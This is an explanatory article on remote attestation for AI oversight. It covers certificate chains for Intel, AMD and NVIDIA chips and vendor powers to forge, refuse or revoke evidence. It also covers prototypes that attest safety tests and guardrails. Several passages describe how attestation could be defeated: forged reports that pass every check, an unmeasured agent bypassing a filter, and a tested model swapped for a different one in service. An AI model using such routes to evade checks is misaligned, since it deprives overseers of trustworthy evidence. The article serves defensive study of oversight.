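# Chip makers as the final guarantors of hardware attestation in AI oversight

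## Remote attestation and the need to trust someone

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer proves to a distant party, with a signed report, what hardware and software it is running. *RFC 9334*, a description of the technique by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes, gives some everyday uses. A bank's servers might refuse to transact with a machine in an unknown state, and a health-care system might refuse to send it patient records. Researchers have more recently proposed using attestation to oversee artificial intelligence. A regulator, an auditor or a treaty body could learn from the reports what an AI company's computers are running without owning them or visiting the building. The reports are credible because a chip maker, usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, vouches for the key that signs them.

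Suppose, for example, that a regulator and an auditor have agreed on a safety test for a language model. The developer will not share the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the auditor will not share the test questions, because the developer could then train the model to pass. So the test runs on a rented server that the auditor does not control. The auditor receives a score and wants to know that the approved test program, and nothing else, produced it.

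Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this arrangement, described in *Attestable Audits*. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks against a small, compressed version of the Llama 3.1 model on an Amazon server. The prototype worked but was slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The team expects that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

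### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The auditor first needs a compact way to identify a program. A cryptographic hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits whether the file is one byte or many gigabytes. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* notes that changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*, compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file and lists two properties that support the comparison. The function is one-way, so nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a hash fixed in advance. It is also collision-resistant, so nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. If the auditor hashes its own copy of the approved program and gets the same result as for the program on the server,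 the two programs are identical for all practical purposes.

But the hash of the approved program is no secret. The server's operator can send it back to the auditor whatever program actually ran.

A digital signature closes part of that gap. The signer has a pair of linked keys, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives to everyone. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if a single bit of the message has changed. A signature shows where a message came from and that nobody altered it, but it does not keep the message confidential, as NIST's *digital signature* entry notes. The auditor can now insist on a signed hash, but an operator can quickly generate a new pair of keys and sign anything it likes, so the auditor has to know whose public key it has.

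A certificate is a small file that contains a public key and the name of its owner, signed by a third party called a certification authority. *Computer Security and the Internet*, a textbook, points out that anyone relying on a certificate must trust the authority to be competent and reliable. They also need the authority's public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher authority, and so on. In a short chain, a top key K₀ signs the certificate for K₁, K₁ signs the certificate for K₂, and K₂ signs the message. The auditor can work backwards from the message to K₀ but has no further key with which to check K₀ itself.

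The top certificate in a chain can carry its own signature. According to O'Reilly's *Certification Authority Certificates*, the authority declares its own key good and the user trusts it. Engineers call such a key a trust anchor. Software that checks chains checks neither the anchor's signature nor its expiry date; the documentation of one such library, docs.rs' *TrustAnchor*, describes the anchor as "trusted by definition". Web browsers rely on trust anchors too, and ship with a built-in list of authorities.

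### The sealed computer inside the computer

Even a certified key is of little use to the auditor if it is stored on the operator's disk. The operator could copy the key, or hash the approved program and then run a different one. The hash and the signature have to come from a part of the machine that the operator cannot access.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a real one), that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner and operating system. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operating system never holds. It also hashes the software it loads into the TEE and records the hash as the measurement. The chip then signs a report containing the measurement, using a secret key stored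 inside it called the attestation key.

The words "and nothing else" in the auditor's demand depend on how the hardware records measurements. Software usually loads in stages, and each stage hashes the next before starting it. In a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that many computers contain, a register accumulates these hashes by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

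where ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end. Because the old value enters the calculation, software can add to the record but cannot go back and edit it. The final value, as Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, puts it, is a function of the exact sequence of components loaded. An extra program slipped in anywhere gives a different number at the end.

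In the prototype, the TEE starts from a public software image and generates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a report containing the image's measurement and the new public key. The developer and the auditor each check this report before encrypting their secrets (the developer's weights and the auditor's test) so that the measured software in that TEE can decrypt them. That software hashes what it has received, runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single score, along with a second signed report that ties the score to the hashes of the model, test code and test data. The second report goes into a public log.

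### The roles and the three checks

RFC 9334 has become the common vocabulary for these exchanges. It assigns roles, which fit the auditor's case as follows.

| Role | Task | In the auditor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The rented server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign securely | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The regulator and auditor for the test program; the chip maker for its own firmware |
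| Verifier | Checks the evidence against endorsements and expected values | The auditor's software, or a service it hires |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The overseer |

Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles. They describe the endorser and the reference value provider as typically a manufacturer, and nothing in the architecture prevents the manufacturer from running the verifier too. An overseer that hires a verifier only has to trust the verifier directly, but the verifier's answer still depends on the manufacturer's endorsements and reference values.

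*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the verifier's job to three checks. In its setting, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications, and an appeals body wants to know whether the agency used the model it declared.

The verifier first checks the report's signature through the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root certificate. If this check fails, either the report did not come from a genuine chip or someone altered it on the way.

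The verifier then compares the measurement with the expected value. A mismatch means that the server loaded something other than the approved program. A match is only as informative as the review behind the expected value. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the Trusted Platform Module specification, warns that a software hash becomes meaningful only when someone ties it to something real, such as an audit.

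The last check is that the report is recent. An operator could run the approved program once, save the report and present it again every month while running something else. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the chip includes it in the report it signs. A report with the right nonce must have been signed after the nonce was created. The measurement in it may still be old, because a chip can sign a hash it recorded at start-up weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues therefore leave it to the signer to ensure that old values still hold.

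Sokolov tested these failures one at a time. A good report with a fresh nonce passed. When he changed the recorded hash that stood for the AI model, the signature remained valid but the measurement no longer matched. An old report failed against a new nonce, and a forged record of the model's output failed when he attached it to a valid report. He used a software imitation of a security chip and a placeholder instead of a real model, so the experiment confirms the logic of the checks but does not show how well a physical chip protects its key.

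### Where the checking stops

The auditor can check the measurement against its own copy of the approved program and the nonce against the one it chose. But the signature chain ends in a key that the auditor must accept from someone else.

*Roots of Trust are difficult* (mjg59, 2023) shows why further checking cannot remove the need to trust someone. When a computer verifies its operating system at start-up, the firmware, which is the first software to run, does the verifying, so everything depends on the firmware. Querying the firmware is useless, because malicious firmware will return the same answer as good firmware. The processor could verify the firmware first, but many processors ship with that verification turned off, and a user who checks the setting does so through an operating system that an attacker may have altered to report that it is on. Someone could also swap in a processor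 that accepts the attacker's keys. The solution is for the lowest component to record its own settings and keys before any changeable software runs, and to sign that record or have it signed.

That lowest component is the root of trust, the part that the user trusts without checking. Birkholz and colleagues similarly write that someone normally has to vouch for a root of trust because the machine generates no evidence about it.

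The trusted party does not have to be the manufacturer. mjg59 uses "trustworthy" to mean trusted by the computer's owner, and thinks it extremely bad to sell devices that deny owners that choice. Birkholz and colleagues describe a simple arrangement for owners checking their own machines, in which the owner acts as endorser and vouches only for devices it possesses. In AI oversight, however, the owner is the party under inspection or rents machines to that party, and an owner who could install the attestation key could sign whatever report it needed. The verifier could instead store the key of a particular device after a security analysis of that device, but chip designs are secret. Christer and Rezabek, in *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, observe that limited transparency about the inner workings of TEEs makes independent assessment difficult. They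 also warn that relying on one vendor can create a single point of failure, but assume for the rest of their analysis that the manufacturer can be fully trusted.

The manufacturer becomes the final guarantor because it was there when the chip got its key. If the factory generates keys outside the chip and copies them across, it has to protect them on the way. It can encrypt them, but that takes another key, which must itself have been installed securely. Birkholz and colleagues call this a recursive problem. In practice the recursion ends with physical security, which in some factories just means locked doors and limited access. A chip that generates its own key and never releases the secret half avoids most of this, but someone must still carry the public half to the certification authority without letting an attacker substitute a different one. In either case, the evidence that a key belongs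 to a genuine chip comes from what happened in the factory, and everyone else learns of it through the manufacturer's certificate.

Sokolov compares the result to a flight recorder. An airline's crew could keep an honest logbook, but investigators prefer the recorder because parties other than the airline build, seal and open it. The analogy explains well why an overseer wants hardware evidence, but it leaves out who sets the standards. Public authorities set the standards for flight recorders, while the makers of TEEs largely decide for themselves which attacks their products should withstand.

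### What the products isolate

The main products isolate different amounts of software. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached mass-market processors in 2015, isolates part of a program. The programmer puts the sensitive part in an "enclave" that even the rest of the program cannot read. Intel's later Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the cloud operator's software underneath it. AMD's SEV-SNP does the same, and a separate security processor on the AMD chip measures the virtual machine and signs the report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates TDX above SGX for AI governance because a virtual machine can in principle hold an entire training job.

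Large models, however, do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), a market that NVIDIA dominates. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the boundary of a protected virtual machine to include the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell hardware encrypts the link between processor and GPU and the links among GPUs. The GPU also issues its own attestation report, which lets a verifier confirm that the device is a genuine NVIDIA product running in confidential mode, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains for the earlier Hopper generation. An audit on such a machine therefore needs two reports, one from the central processor and one from the GPU, and usually depends on two manufacturers. The audit fails if either manufacturer's assurance is false.

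Sokolov writes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". An auditor unwilling to take the server operator's word ends up taking the word of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA instead. For a company that only wants to keep its data safe in a rented data centre, this is an ordinary commercial judgement, and it can buy from someone else. But an overseer acts for the public, and its findings bind companies, and perhaps states under a treaty, that had no say in choosing the guarantor. It is unclear how much AI oversight is worth when its final guarantor is a private firm that nobody elected.

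## Whose keys the chain ends at, and what the vendor can do with them

The auditor depends on the chip maker through a short chain of certificates. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each publish their chain, so anyone can trace a report from the key that signed it to the chip maker's top-level certificate, called the vendor root certificate. Each firm uses different names for the links ("CA" stands for certification authority).

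| Link | Intel | AMD | AMD, cloud provider's key | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key that signs the report | Attestation key | Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | Device key |
| What vouches for that key | The machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which has a PCK certificate | VCEK certificate | VLEK certificate | Device certificate |
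| Intermediate authority | PCK Processor CA or PCK Platform CA | AMD SEV Key (ASK) | AMD SEV-VLEK Key (ASVK) | Two levels of device intermediates (L3 and L2) |
| Vendor root certificate | Intel SGX Root CA | AMD Root Key (ARK) | AMD Root Key (ARK) | NVIDIA device root |

### From the report to the root

Suppose the auditor's rented server has an Intel processor and runs the safety test in a virtual machine protected by TDX. The virtual machine requests a report from the processor. The report contains the virtual machine's measurements and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies, which include the auditor's nonce. Only software on the same server can check this report, so the server passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel-signed program that runs outside the virtual machine. The Quoting Enclave derives an attestation key from a secret in the processor and uses it to sign the report.

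Another Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, then vouches for the attestation key by signing it with the PCK. Intel's specification for these certificates (2020) describes the PCK as unique to one processor, or one multi-processor machine, at one level of security updates. The Processor CA signs the PCK certificate for single-processor machines, and the Platform CA signs it for multi-processor machines. The Intel SGX Root CA signs both CAs' certificates and its own, which is valid until the end of 2049. The names date from SGX, but TDX reports use the same chain. Engineers at CENSUS, an Athens security company, traced the keys and certificates on a Google Cloud server and found that they worked as expected (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025).

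AMD's chain has fewer steps, because the security processor on the chip signs the report directly with the VCEK. The key is "versioned" because it changes when the firmware does, so each VCEK certificate covers one chip running one set of firmware versions. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each product family normally has its own root key, with a certificate that lasts 25 years. AMD creates VCEK certificates on request and does not store copies. Customers can request certificates for firmware that AMD has not yet released, so that an urgent update does not have to wait for new certificates.

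Cloud providers can use the VLEK instead. As AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) explains, this key is unique to a provider and a firmware version. Its certificate identifies the provider in place of the chip identifier found in a VCEK certificate. An overseer who receives a report signed with a VLEK learns that it came from one of the provider's AMD machines but cannot tell which. That may be enough to check a single test, but it is a poor basis for counting chips.

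Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* describes how NVIDIA's certification authority certifies the public half of a key unique to each GPU. NVIDIA lists two levels of intermediate certificates between the device and the root. As ksayid explains in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, the verifier replaces the root it receives with a copy it already trusts. Otherwise the server's operator could send a chain that ends in a root the operator created.

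NVIDIA also supplies the verifier with the expected measurements, which it calls "golden" measurements. Its *Architecture Overview* describes one service that provides them in signed form and another that gives the current status of the certificates behind them. A third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, carries out the whole verification and returns a signed result.

### How the secrets get into the chip

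Each chain starts from a secret that the manufacturer writes into the chip's fuses, tiny components that can be set only once. Intel writes two such secrets. The Root Provisioning Key is the source of the PCK, which lets the processor prove that it is genuine. The Root Seal Key is the source of the attestation key and of the keys that software in a TEE uses to encrypt data for storage.

Intel keeps a copy of the Root Provisioning Key. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, which relies on older documentation, Intel generates one for each processor, burns it into the fuses and stores the copy in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys. Intel no longer publishes documentation about this key. Outsiders know many of the other details only because academic researchers worked them out from Intel's patents, according to Mithril Security's *Another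 Intel SGX Security Flaw*.

Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* states that Intel keeps its copy of the Root Provisioning Key to support attestation. Each time Intel fixes a security flaw, every affected processor needs a new PCK and a certificate for it. With its copy, Intel can calculate the new public key and issue the certificate without any secret leaving the processor. But anyone who can calculate the public key this way can also calculate the private key.

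Intel treats the Root Seal Key differently. It generates the key at random, burns it into the processor, and says it then removes all traces of the key from its systems. If so, the key passes through those systems at least briefly.

Deleting the Root Seal Key protects the data that customers store, but it does not stop Intel from forging the reports that an overseer relies on. CENSUS points out that Intel could re-sign a tampered report and the certificate chain would still be valid. It says this is because only Intel has access to the private half of the PCK. That cannot be quite right, since Intel's specification says that the Provisioning Certification Enclave on the customer's machine signs with this key. Both the processor and Intel can probably derive it, which is enough for CENSUS's conclusion. With the PCK, Intel could certify a new attestation key of its own and use that key to sign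 any report, without needing the Root Seal Key.

In servers with more than one processor, which include many AI servers, the processors jointly create root keys for the whole machine, and Intel receives these keys when the owner registers it. If the owner registers directly with Intel's registration service, Intel stores the root keys. If the owner instead sends them with a request for a PCK certificate, Intel calculates the PCK and discards the root keys immediately. The certificate's CachedKeys field records whether Intel stored them. An overseer could insist on machines whose root keys Intel had discarded, but it would be relying on Intel's own statement that it had done so.

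AMD's certificates suggest that it keeps chip secrets too. According to enclaive's documentation, the VCEK depends on secrets in the chip and on the firmware version. If AMD can certify a chip's key for firmware that the chip has never run, it must be able to calculate that key without the chip, so it must hold the chip's secret or something equivalent. AMD almost certainly holds the secret behind the VLEK, because its own key service supplies the cloud provider with the material from which that key is derived.

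NVIDIA writes that a GPU's private signing key is fused at manufacture and "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". This describes the finished chip and leaves open whether the factory's equipment or a database ever held a copy of the key.

No one outside these firms can check that a firm has deleted a secret, because copying a number leaves no mark on the chip. An inspector could watch the production line, but would have to know about every computer the number passed through. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions behind the current products, including that the factory built the chip as designed and that nobody, not even the manufacturer, learned the root secret. Intel's Root Provisioning Key violates the assumption about the root secret by design. Bellemare is writing for blockchain developers, who would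 like to trust no central party, and an overseer might accept a weaker guarantee.

Even if the vendor deleted every copy it held of the chips' private keys, it could still use its root key to certify a key that was never in any chip.

### What the vendor can do

Misuse that helps a chip's owner deceive the overseer is much harder to detect than misuse that hurts the owner, because an owner who is hurt tends to complain, while one who benefits has every reason to keep quiet.

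Intel could use its power to certify keys to fake the auditor's safety test. It could create a key on an ordinary computer, issue a PCK certificate for it and use it to vouch for an invented attestation key. With the attestation key, it could sign a report containing the approved program's measurement and the auditor's nonce, and the report would pass all three checks although no TEE had run anything. To deliver the report to the auditor, Intel would need the server operator's help or control of the connection. Each PCK certificate identifies a processor or machine, so an overseer with its own inventory of machines might notice a report from one that was not on it. But if Intel used a real machine's stored root key, the report would match the inventory, and the only clue might be two incompatible reports attributed to the same machine.

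CENSUS considers such a forgery unlikely, and chip makers do have a good commercial reason to avoid it, since one caught doing this would lose the trust of every customer who pays for the feature. But that deterrent depends on the forgery being detected, and hardly anyone is in a position to detect it.

The vendor can also refuse to certify a key. Intel's service rejects requests for processors that it does not recognise, that Intel has revoked, or whose security updates are too old. The owner notices at once. The server still works as a computer, but it can no longer produce evidence that a verifier will accept. The overseer sees only that the evidence is missing, as it would if an AI company were trying to avoid inspection. The company would have to persuade the overseer that the chip maker was at fault, and the chip maker would hold most of the relevant records. Certificates that the owner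 has already downloaded reduce the effect, since Intel's and AMD's last for about seven years, but they do not help new machines or machines with new firmware.

Intel once had much wider power to refuse. Early SGX processors would start a production enclave only with a launch token from an enclave that Intel supplied, and developers needed Intel's approval to get one. In *Intel SGX Explained* (2016), Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas of MIT argued that security did not require this and that it was really a licensing system, which made Intel an intermediary between the makers of enclave software and their customers. They thought that, given Intel's share of the processor market, the system could help decide which software companies succeeded. Developers whom Intel turned away would have known, but could have done little about it. Intel later made processors on which the machine's owner can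 choose whose enclave issues the tokens.

Revocation is the vendor's most public power. Intel publishes signed lists of revoked certificates, one from the root and one from each intermediate authority. Everyone can download the same lists, so an outsider who keeps old copies can see what changed and when. AMD publishes a list for each product family, but the list seems too coarse to identify a single chip. Revocation lists normally identify a certificate by issuer and serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero.

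NVIDIA answers queries about individual device certificates in real time. In principle it could give different answers to different people, who would find out only if they kept the signed answers and compared them. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* turns off both the signature check on the answer and the nonce. It is presumably meant for a quick test, but a verifier who copied it unchanged could accept a forged or outdated answer.

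A vendor could also misuse this power by not revoking a key it knows is compromised, and only people who know about the compromise could notice. Under the earliest SGX scheme, Intel listed a private key as compromised only after someone had given Intel the key, so a stolen key would not have been listed if the thief kept it secret.

The vendor decides which firmware counts as genuine by setting the reference values. If it published the measurement of a flawed or doctored version, every verifier that uses those values would accept that version. The values are public, so many people could notice a new one, but to confirm which firmware it came from, they would have to build the same firmware from source code and check that the hash matches.

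CENSUS tried to reproduce Intel's software in 2025. Intel publishes the source code of the Quoting Enclave, and CENSUS rebuilt a version of it and got the hash Intel had published. CENSUS found no official way to do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that keeps protected virtual machines separate from the cloud operator. The field that should identify the module's signer was also empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel was the signer. Outsiders could therefore have detected a doctored Quoting Enclave but had to take the TDX module's measurement on trust. Intel also signs the data that a processor's trusted status depends on.

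NVIDIA can withdraw the reference values it publishes. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that when this happens, the affected driver or firmware version is no longer usable and users must switch to another. Users would notice immediately, and switching is not always easy. When CENSUS installed a newer driver than the one in NVIDIA's deployment guide, the virtual machine crashed.

Signing firmware may be the vendor's most far-reaching power, because the firmware helps produce the evidence. NVIDIA has built GPUs that authenticate their firmware since its Volta V100. This stops an operator from loading altered firmware, but it would not stop NVIDIA from signing a special version for one customer. If the altered part sat below the component that takes the measurements, the attestation report might not show the change. An outside researcher who obtained a copy of the firmware could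 try to work out what it did, but NVIDIA has since added firmware encryption to protect against attackers, which also makes independent inspection harder.

Finally, the vendor can run the verifier. At first, Intel did this for all SGX users. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) describes a free online service, run by Intel, that checked whether an enclave was genuine. To protect privacy, each processor signed as an anonymous member of a group, so the signature did not identify the machine. But because Intel took part in every check, it could have given one customer a false answer, and that customer would have had no independent way to find out.

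Some customers did not want to outsource the decision. Intel also mentions distributed applications that work better without a single point of verification, and organisations whose rules conflict with anonymous signatures. Intel responded with Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the system of PCK certificates it uses now. A verifier downloads the certificates, revocation lists and update data in advance and checks attestations itself, offline if necessary. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists DCAP as the only method that SGX currently supports and the anonymous online service as discontinued. Intel no longer takes part in each check, but every check still ends at its root certificate.

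Intel now sells a newer hosted verifier, Trust Authority, which takes a report and returns a signed verdict. CENSUS tested both this service and the do-it-yourself method. It advises Trust Authority customers to compare the verdict with the original report. A bug it found in the service, which it reported to Intel and describes as non-malicious, showed why this matters. An overseer who keeps the original reports, and not only the verdicts, can have a different verifier check them later and could catch a false verdict that way.

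Checking locally helps less with NVIDIA's GPUs. Trust Authority can check GPU evidence with a local component instead of calling NVIDIA's hosted verifier, but Intel notes that this component still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A local verifier would catch NVIDIA misreporting the result of a check but not publishing a bad reference value.

### Two reports from one server

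For a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the auditor receives two reports. The certificate chain for the virtual machine's report ends at the Intel SGX Root CA, and the chain for the GPU's report ends at NVIDIA's device root. The auditor also has to know that the reports belong together. Otherwise an operator could send a genuine report from the virtual machine with a genuine one from a GPU in another building.

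CENSUS worked on this problem in 2025 with early-access Google Cloud machines that combined Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Trust Authority was supposed to check the two reports together, but compatibility problems prevented this on Google Cloud at the time, so the engineers linked the reports by hand.

In this procedure, the client (here, the auditor) sends a nonce to the virtual machine. Software in the virtual machine creates a new key pair and a certificate for it, then requests an Intel report containing the nonce and the hash of the certificate. The auditor checks the report's chain of signatures up to Intel's root. The auditor can then use the certificate to open an encrypted connection and be confident that the other end is the virtual machine that Intel's processor measured.

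Next, the auditor asks the virtual machine, over the encrypted connection, to attest its GPU. The software generates a new nonce, confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in development mode, and obtains a signed token from the GPU attestation process. The auditor uploads the confidential test only after checking the token with NVIDIA's service and against its own policy.

Software links the two reports. The Intel report covers the certificate but doesn't identify the GPU, and the GPU's report is produced in response to a nonce that the virtual machine chose. The auditor has reviewed the program that set up the connection, and Intel vouches that this program is running, so the auditor believes that this GPU is attached to this virtual machine. Intel similarly writes that the trust model of a GPU's TEE relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU.

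Intel's signature matters more than NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's assurance is false, the auditor can't be sure what happened on the GPU but can still rely on what Intel's processor measured. If Intel's assurance is false, the auditor can't rely on those measurements or on the link between the processor and the GPU. It then has evidence only that a genuine NVIDIA GPU in the right mode exists somewhere.

CENSUS also found a gap between the two reports. The GPU measures its own firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but the GPU's report does not vouch for the driver, the program on the processor's side that controls the GPU. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the setup of the encrypted session between the two chips. The terms are easy to misread, since NVIDIA publishes reference values that it labels "driver", and a user on its developer forum had to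 ask *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

The solution is to have the processor's side check the driver, for example by measuring every file before it runs or by verifying the whole disk. An auditor who checked both reports but didn't ask for this would have two valid signatures but no check of the driver.

Using an AMD processor would replace Intel's root with AMD's and leave the rest of the problem much the same. An overseer also cannot simply add its own root to NVIDIA's. NVIDIA does not support third-party attestation certificates on the separate security chips that serve as external roots of trust in some of its products.

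Google also supplied the virtual firmware, the first software to run in the protected virtual machine. CENSUS could reproduce the firmware's measurement with a tool that Google provides, but Google did not publish the source code. CENSUS could therefore confirm that the firmware was the version Google had released, but it had to take the operator's word for what the firmware did.

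## What AI oversight wants proved, and what the signature proves

Once the auditor trusts Intel and NVIDIA, it still has to work out what their signatures are evidence for. Proponents of attestation for AI oversight want it to support several different claims. A regulator might want to know that an agreed safety test ran on the model a company named. A treaty body might want to know that a data centre ran the workload its owner declared, or that an exported chip is still where it should be. A user might want to know that a guardrail, a filter on an AI system's inputs and outputs, was running when the system answered.

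### A safety test on the stated model

The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues ran on an Amazon server addresses the safety test in three steps. First, a TEE compresses the developer's model and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version. The team needed this step because the protected part of the server had too little memory for the full model. Second, the audit produces the signed score. Third, when a member of the public uses the model, another TEE fetches the earlier statements from the public log and compares the model's hash with the one they contain. If the hashes differ, it stops. Otherwise, it answers the user and signs the answer, the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score together. Without this last step, a company could submit a safe model for testing and serve a different one.

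The result is a chain:

original model → compressed model → audit score → answer to a user

A signed report supports each link, but the link between the two models shows only how the TEE made one from the other, not that they behave alike. In the team's tests they differed somewhat. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Its summaries were less similar to reference summaries (0.47 against 0.58), while the rates of toxic output were close (2.4% and 2.6%). A regulator who took the signed score to be the full model's score would be somewhat wrong, even though every signature was valid.

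The protected run produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At the paper's prices, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the processor without protection.

Schnabl and colleagues concede that everyone taking part must trust the maker of the protected hardware. In their prototype, the maker is Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which designed the isolation system (Nitro Enclaves) and also operates the server. AWS signs the hardware evidence too, although the auditor wanted that evidence so that it would not have to trust the server's operator.

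Sources disagree about how well Nitro protects against Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues say it has full memory encryption that defeats physical attackers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, says that Nitro has no memory encryption and does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. If the second account is right, the prototype protects the developer and the auditor from each other but not from Amazon.

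To avoid depending on one chip maker, the team proposes running the same audit on several makers' hardware and letting each party choose which result to believe. This makes the score harder to fake, but it increases the risk of theft, because the model and the test questions are then in several TEEs and a leak from any one of them is enough to expose the secrets.

### A guardrail in force

Attestation can also cover a filter that runs on every answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts by describing a user talking to somebody else's AI agent online. The developer claims to run a well-known safety filter but will not publish the agent, because its instructions are a trade secret, so the user has no way to check.

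The solution is a public program that contains the filter and controls everything that passes into and out of the agent. The TEE measures this program when it starts, but does not measure the private agent that the program then loads. For each response the TEE signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the response. The user compares the measurement with that of the published program.

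Jin and colleagues tested their system by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed report in 100 and the response itself in another 100. The check caught every change. Running inside the TEE made responses and filtering about 34% slower on average. Producing the report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The server cost only 19 cents an hour, but that was 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough.

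The proof does not show that the filter works. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test data, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. A malicious developer can study the filter's published code and practise getting harmful answers past it. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. Also, if the public program has a flaw that lets the unmeasured agent run commands in the TEE, the agent can bypass the filter while the measurement remains correct.

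The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, also ran outside the TEE, and the content filter ran through another outside service. The signature therefore covers the program that called these services but not how they processed the calls.

Jin and colleagues trust AWS to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. They argue that this adds no new party to trust, since the developer already uses AWS. That is true of the developer, but the user, whom the proof is supposed to convince, did not choose AWS.

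### A declared workload, and how ready the tools are

Nobody has a comparable prototype for a large training run. The aim is to let a developer show a regulator, without revealing the model, that it did not use a prohibited dataset or that its training stayed under an agreed amount of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit. The chip's firmware would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights, hash it and send the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later sample chips and check whether the logs fit the declared training run.

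*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates this and nineteen other mechanisms for overseeing inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users. The scale has four ratings: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative. The ratings relevant to attestation follow.

| Mechanism | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting an AI workload in a TEE | Requires R&D | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
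| Remote attestation with today's commercial TEEs | Near-term | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Remote attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Locating a chip by its response time | Near-term | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
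| Register of chips | Near-term | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term | Ansari, *Beyond Training* |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Ansari, *Beyond Training* |
| Evaluation report without cryptographic proof | Currently deployable | Ansari, *Beyond Training* |
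| Evaluation report with cryptographic proof | Requires R&D | Ansari, *Beyond Training* |

Attestation looks closer to practical use for inference than for training, partly because the task is smaller. A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and Ansari's training rating relied on sources that found no support for protected work across several GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation weakens that reason by encrypting the links among GPUs, but attesting an entire training cluster is still a much bigger job. For inference, Ansari thinks the obstacle is commercial. The protected hardware is on the market, but none of the four AI services he surveyed (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's and Amazon's) offers customers attested inference through its ordinary interface.

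These are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty inference mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. In *Beyond Training*, "deployable" means only that the mechanism has a commercial basis, not that a regulator could rely on it.

Ansari sets a higher standard for treaties than for domestic law. He lists TEE attestation among the tools best suited to a domestic regulator. For a treaty, he puts more weight on physical inspection, supply chain controls, proof of training and on-chip counters of computation, most of which are unfinished.

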